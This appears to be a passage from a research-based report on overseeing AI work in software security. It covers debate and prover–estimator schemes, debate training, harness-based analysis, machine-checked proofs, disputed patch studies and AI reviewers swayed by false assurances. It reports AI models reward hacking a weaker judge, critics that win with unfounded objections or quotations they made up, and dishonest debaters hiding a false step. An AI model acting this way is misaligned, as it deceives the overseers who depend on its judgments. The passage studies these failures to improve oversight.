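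The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would support the false answer, sounds natural, and has about an even chance of being true. It then supports that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the argument rests on many plausible steps, and even the debater may not know which of them are false.

The same thing could happen with an all-clear for a large program. Suppose the defender argues that each of 300 routes to the database is safe, giving one reason per route, and one reason is wrong. The accuser suspects a flaw, perhaps because programs of this kind usually have one, but can't find it. If the reviewer has time to check 15 of the reasons, she has a 5% chance of checking the one that is wrong. In the other 95% of cases, everything she checks is correct, as it would be if the program were safe. She also can't reject every argument of this length,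 since an honest case for the safety of a large program may need as many steps.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Theorists have since proposed prover–estimator debate to avoid this problem, in which one AI breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou trained language models with this method and, in *When Debate Fails*, describe misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

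### Training models to debate

The experiments with people all used models not trained to debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Training could make debaters better at exposing errors or at fooling the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems and a weaker AI as the judge. In the comparison run, a model wrote solutions and received a reward when the judge accepted them. Like the models trained on human approval, it soon learned to get approval without being right. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or another participant. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

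In the debate run, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall on questions without known answers.

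The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its comments grew longer until it won almost every exchange, because the judge favored lengthy text. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting comments to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will normally produce critics that fool the judge.

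A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, published the same year, was less reassuring. Their solver became more accurate, but their critic increasingly won with unfounded objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems in that experiment were easier, so the model could solve most of them at the start and had less to gain from honest improvement.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't prevent this behavior. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected them. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and instead criticized ambiguities in the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, although its replies were full of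 capital letters and accusations.

Training an accuser this way would reward it for making safe code look dangerous. A security company could instead reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which requires examples with known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this too. The critic learned to recognize wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

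## Replacing the argument with a test or a proof

A reviewer who has read a debate still has to decide which side to believe. In some newer designs, the model sets up a calculation and a conventional program carries it out, so nobody has to believe the model's text. People have less to judge, but they still have to check that the program answered the right question.

### A convincing reason to dismiss a real bug

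The main example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* is a bug in Android's audio software. An AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked it. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```
long value[128];      // numbers that an attacker can choose
int  items[16];

if (value[0] > 16) return ERROR;
int n = value[0];
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
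```

A scanner warned that the last line could write past the end of `items`, which has 16 places numbered 0 to 15. The warning is correct because the program rejects values above 16 but accepts negative ones. `value[0]` holds 64 bits and `n` holds only 32, so copying one into the other cuts off the upper half. −4,294,967,279 therefore passes the check, becomes 17 in `n`, and makes the loop write to `items[16]`. The obvious argument against the warning, that the check keeps `i` from exceeding 15, overlooks negative values.

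### How EVIDENT divides the work

The researchers built a system called EVIDENT, in which a language model prepares the analysis but doesn't decide the outcome:

1. A scanner reports a warning and the path that the attacker's data takes through the program.
2. The language model looks up the relevant code and writes a harness, a small program that sets up whatever the flagged code needs and then runs it.
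3. EVIDENT checks the harness for mistakes that could hide the bug, and sends it back to the model if it finds any.
4. Eva, a conventional analyzer, works out which values each variable in the harness could take. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the reported error is impossible for all of them. Otherwise a person has to look at it.

Eva is a sound analyzer, so it never rules out an error that could occur in the program it analyzes. However, it analyzes the harness, not the original program. For the audio bug, a model could write a harness in which `value[0]` lies between 0 and 16, because ordinary apps use those values. Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, and the bug would stay hidden.

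EVIDENT therefore requires the model to let every number that an attacker controls take any value its type allows. It also checks that the analysis reaches the flagged line and doesn't bypass part of the reported path. In one harness, the model had left out a function that the driver normally calls, so the driver took a fallback route that skipped the suspicious code. Assumptions like these are lines of code in a harness, so another program can check them, whereas a reviewer could easily overlook them in a written justification.

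### Fewer correct decisions, but no missed bugs

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, the software that connects the core of the operating system to the phone's hardware. Forty of the warnings were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared EVIDENT with BugLens, an earlier AI filter, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the complete source code. In both of those systems, a language model makes the final decision. All results in the table use GPT-5.5.

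| System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

With three other models, EVIDENT removed 78 to 98 false alarms and again dismissed no real bugs. Across all four models, it removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms. BugLens dismissed at least four real bugs with every model.

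EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table because accuracy weights a missed bug and a false alarm equally. Compared with BugLens, it leaves reviewers 25 more false alarms to check but keeps 14 more real bugs. It is therefore the better choice if missing a bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as checking a false alarm. This assumes that reviewers recognize the 40 real bugs among the 98 remaining warnings.

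The researchers also tested which restrictions mattered. When the model could choose the input values itself and nothing checked the harness, the system dismissed nine real bugs. With full input ranges but no harness checks, it dismissed one. In another test, GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing Eva's results. It removed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did and dismissed four real bugs. For three of those bugs, it reasoned incorrectly about how the programming language C handles whole numbers, the same behavior that makes the audio bug hard to see.

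Missing none of the 40 real bugs doesn't guarantee that the method will never miss one. The harness checks catch common mistakes but don't prove that the harness preserves every way of triggering the error. With only 40 bugs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. All but one of the 40 came from the same scanner, and the researchers developed the checks on these same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. Someone who doubts a dismissal can at least read the harness and rerun the analysis.

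### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

EVIDENT settles one warning at a time, while a formal proof can rule out a whole class of errors in a program. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote them for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company.

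The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that the program wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

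*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs. Nobody has to read them, because a program called Rocq checks every step against fixed rules of logic, and a persuasive explanation from Claude can't make Rocq accept a false step.

OpenNET reports that the attempts also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where the code could write past the end of a block of memory. In some cases Claude had to fix a bug before it could complete the proof. The proof then covers only the repaired version and gives no assurance to anyone still running the old code.

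### The property that a person still has to read

Someone still has to read the statement that Claude proved. It is roughly that the test program, built for a RISC-V chip and running as a single thread, never crashes with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that statement limits the result. For example, if the test program calls only some of the library's functions, the proof doesn't cover the others.

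The proof also covers only memory errors. The online shop could have a perfect proof and still leak every order through line 42, because the database would run the hostile command without crashing.

To rule out that attack, the shop would need a different property, such as "whatever text a customer types, the query returns only orders whose reference equals that text". A reviewer could read this much faster than the code. But it doesn't require the order to belong to the customer, so a proof could succeed even if anyone could view a stranger's order by guessing its reference number. Reviewers may well overlook such a gap, since the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw.

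A common property like "no memory errors" avoids some of this difficulty because it means the same thing for every library. A published standard can also help because it lets the reviewer start from rules that people have already written. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the standard for its data format.

Besides the property, reviewers need to check whether the proof is about the code that actually runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software toolkit into Lean, a language for writing proofs. This led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, agree that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about a translation doesn't establish that the original code is correct. This is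 less of a problem for the 123 library proofs because they are about the compiled code that the chip runs.

"Formally verified" can therefore mean very different things, as *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) also argues. If a company uses the phrase in an audit report without stating which property was proved, the reader has to take another claim on trust.

### How 26% and 86% of AI patches can both succeed

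Most software has no proof of correctness, so people usually judge a security patch by testing it. A 2026 dispute shows how much the result depends on the test.

For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recent vulnerabilities, including flaws in Linux and Chrome. The researchers chose flaws that required changes in several places. Of the 6,080 patches analyzed, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behavior, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

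In September, the security firm Trail of Bits objected that some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test their work, and that 1Password had left the models at their default reasoning settings. Its review, which Wheeler summarizes, found that 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Trail of Bits thought this figure greatly overstated how many patches were full repairs.

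The percentages measure different things. For each test, the last column of the table shows a patch for the online shop that would pass that test but fail the one below it.

| Test | Share that passed | Example for line 42 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied exploit no longer works | 86% of 3,067 | Reject the exact text `' OR '1'='1` |
| The flaw is gone and no new one has appeared | 46.1% of 6,080 | Accept only digits, although some order references contain letters |
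| Unrelated behavior is also unchanged | 26.0% of 6,080 | Send the text to the database separately from the command |

An attacker could get past the first patch by typing `' OR '2'='2`. The models made a similar mistake with Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. They often neutralized selected characters in the user's text, which could stop the known attack. But the text still reached a component that runs instructions hidden in it, so a differently worded attack might work. The correct fix was to replace that component with a restricted one.

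Maintainers ask for a proof of concept because it can show that a flaw exists. It cannot show that a patch has removed the flaw, because if the same attack fails on the patched program, that shows only that one input no longer works.

### Doubts about the 26% figure

Trail of Bits makes a fair point about the prompts, but the prompts explain only part of the low success rate. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with incorrect guidance. These results don't resolve the objections about testing and reasoning settings, though, and more effort might have produced better patches.

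The grading is a more serious weakness. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, explains that the two models graded the patches, including their own, so the 26% is largely an AI's judgment of AI-written code. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points to the paper's own figures on the graders' reliability. Their grades matched the researchers' assessments only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches contained a bug that was also in the maintainers' first fix. The graders, who had that fix as their reference answer, noticed the bug in only 24 of those patches.

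Because of these missed bugs, the true share of clean fixes could be even lower than 26%, but the restrictive prompts and settings probably made the models look worse than they are. Neither side of the dispute is entirely independent. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching program that the 1Password paper criticizes, and that it had previously employed all three of the paper's researchers.

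Stricter tests by others give results between the two figures. PatchBench, a separate study that Wheeler cites, covered a variety of flaws in C and C++ code. It checked whether each patch fixed more than the example input without breaking the program. AI systems succeeded about half the time, and the best one solved 59% of the tasks. Passing tests was often not enough in ordinary programming either. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. The study used models available up to late 2025 and gave them no chance to respond to feedback.

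Better tests can catch some weak patches automatically. A benchmark from Meta (2025) checks whether the original crash still occurs, then fuzzes the patched program and compares its behavior with that of a correctly repaired version. But the comparison needs a correct repair, which nobody has when the flaw is new. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that checking a complex patch often requires as much understanding as writing one. If so, then by Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, an explanation attached to the patch should do little to help reviewers.

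### Whether an AI reviewer escapes the human problem

The AI auditors that Liu and Gao tested accepted a tool's false assurances more readily than its false alarms. A company that asks another AI to check the patches and warnings could have the same problem, even though a model doesn't get tired or bored.

Liu and Gao first saw this pattern in four model configurations, then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven more. False assurances made these seven models call vulnerable code safe 11 percentage points more often than true notes about the same operations did. Contrary to expectation, false alarms made the models call repaired code unsafe 6 points less often. The two effects differed by 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). In four of the seven models, false assurances significantly reduced the share of real flaws found, by 13 to 19 points.

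The models' answers show the same pattern, with some exceptions:

| Model | Disputed false alarms | Disputed false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 75% | 39% |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 53% | 58% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |

These rates are probably too low, because the researchers looked for disputes by searching the answers for typical phrases and missed some. The exceptions are also less reassuring than they look. Kimi-k2.6 called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so it wrongly flagged most of the repaired code. False assurances had no effect on qwen-plus in the first set of functions, but in a later set they lowered its detection of real flaws by 11 points.

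In one variant, Liu and Gao printed the text of every cited line beside the note, but the models still didn't use contradictions between the two unless a separate step told them to check the claim. For example, a false note might cite line 12 as the place where the program checks a number, when line 12 contained only `return -1;`. Leaving out all assurances wasn't a good solution either, because it lowered detection of real flaws by 10 points when the notes were true.

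True notes measurably improved accuracy only when the model judged the code before seeing them, with a gain of 5 points in a preliminary comparison. Judging the code first did little to counter false assurances.

Even the separate checking step has a drawback, because a model that often rejects concerns can also reject a correct warning, as Codex did with many of the real Android bugs. When deepseek-chat checked true notes, it rejected 2% of the assurances but 45% of the concerns. Some of those concerns may not have been real vulnerabilities, since the notes listed anything that a function didn't guarantee by itself. The step also didn't reduce accuracy in the main test when the notes were true.
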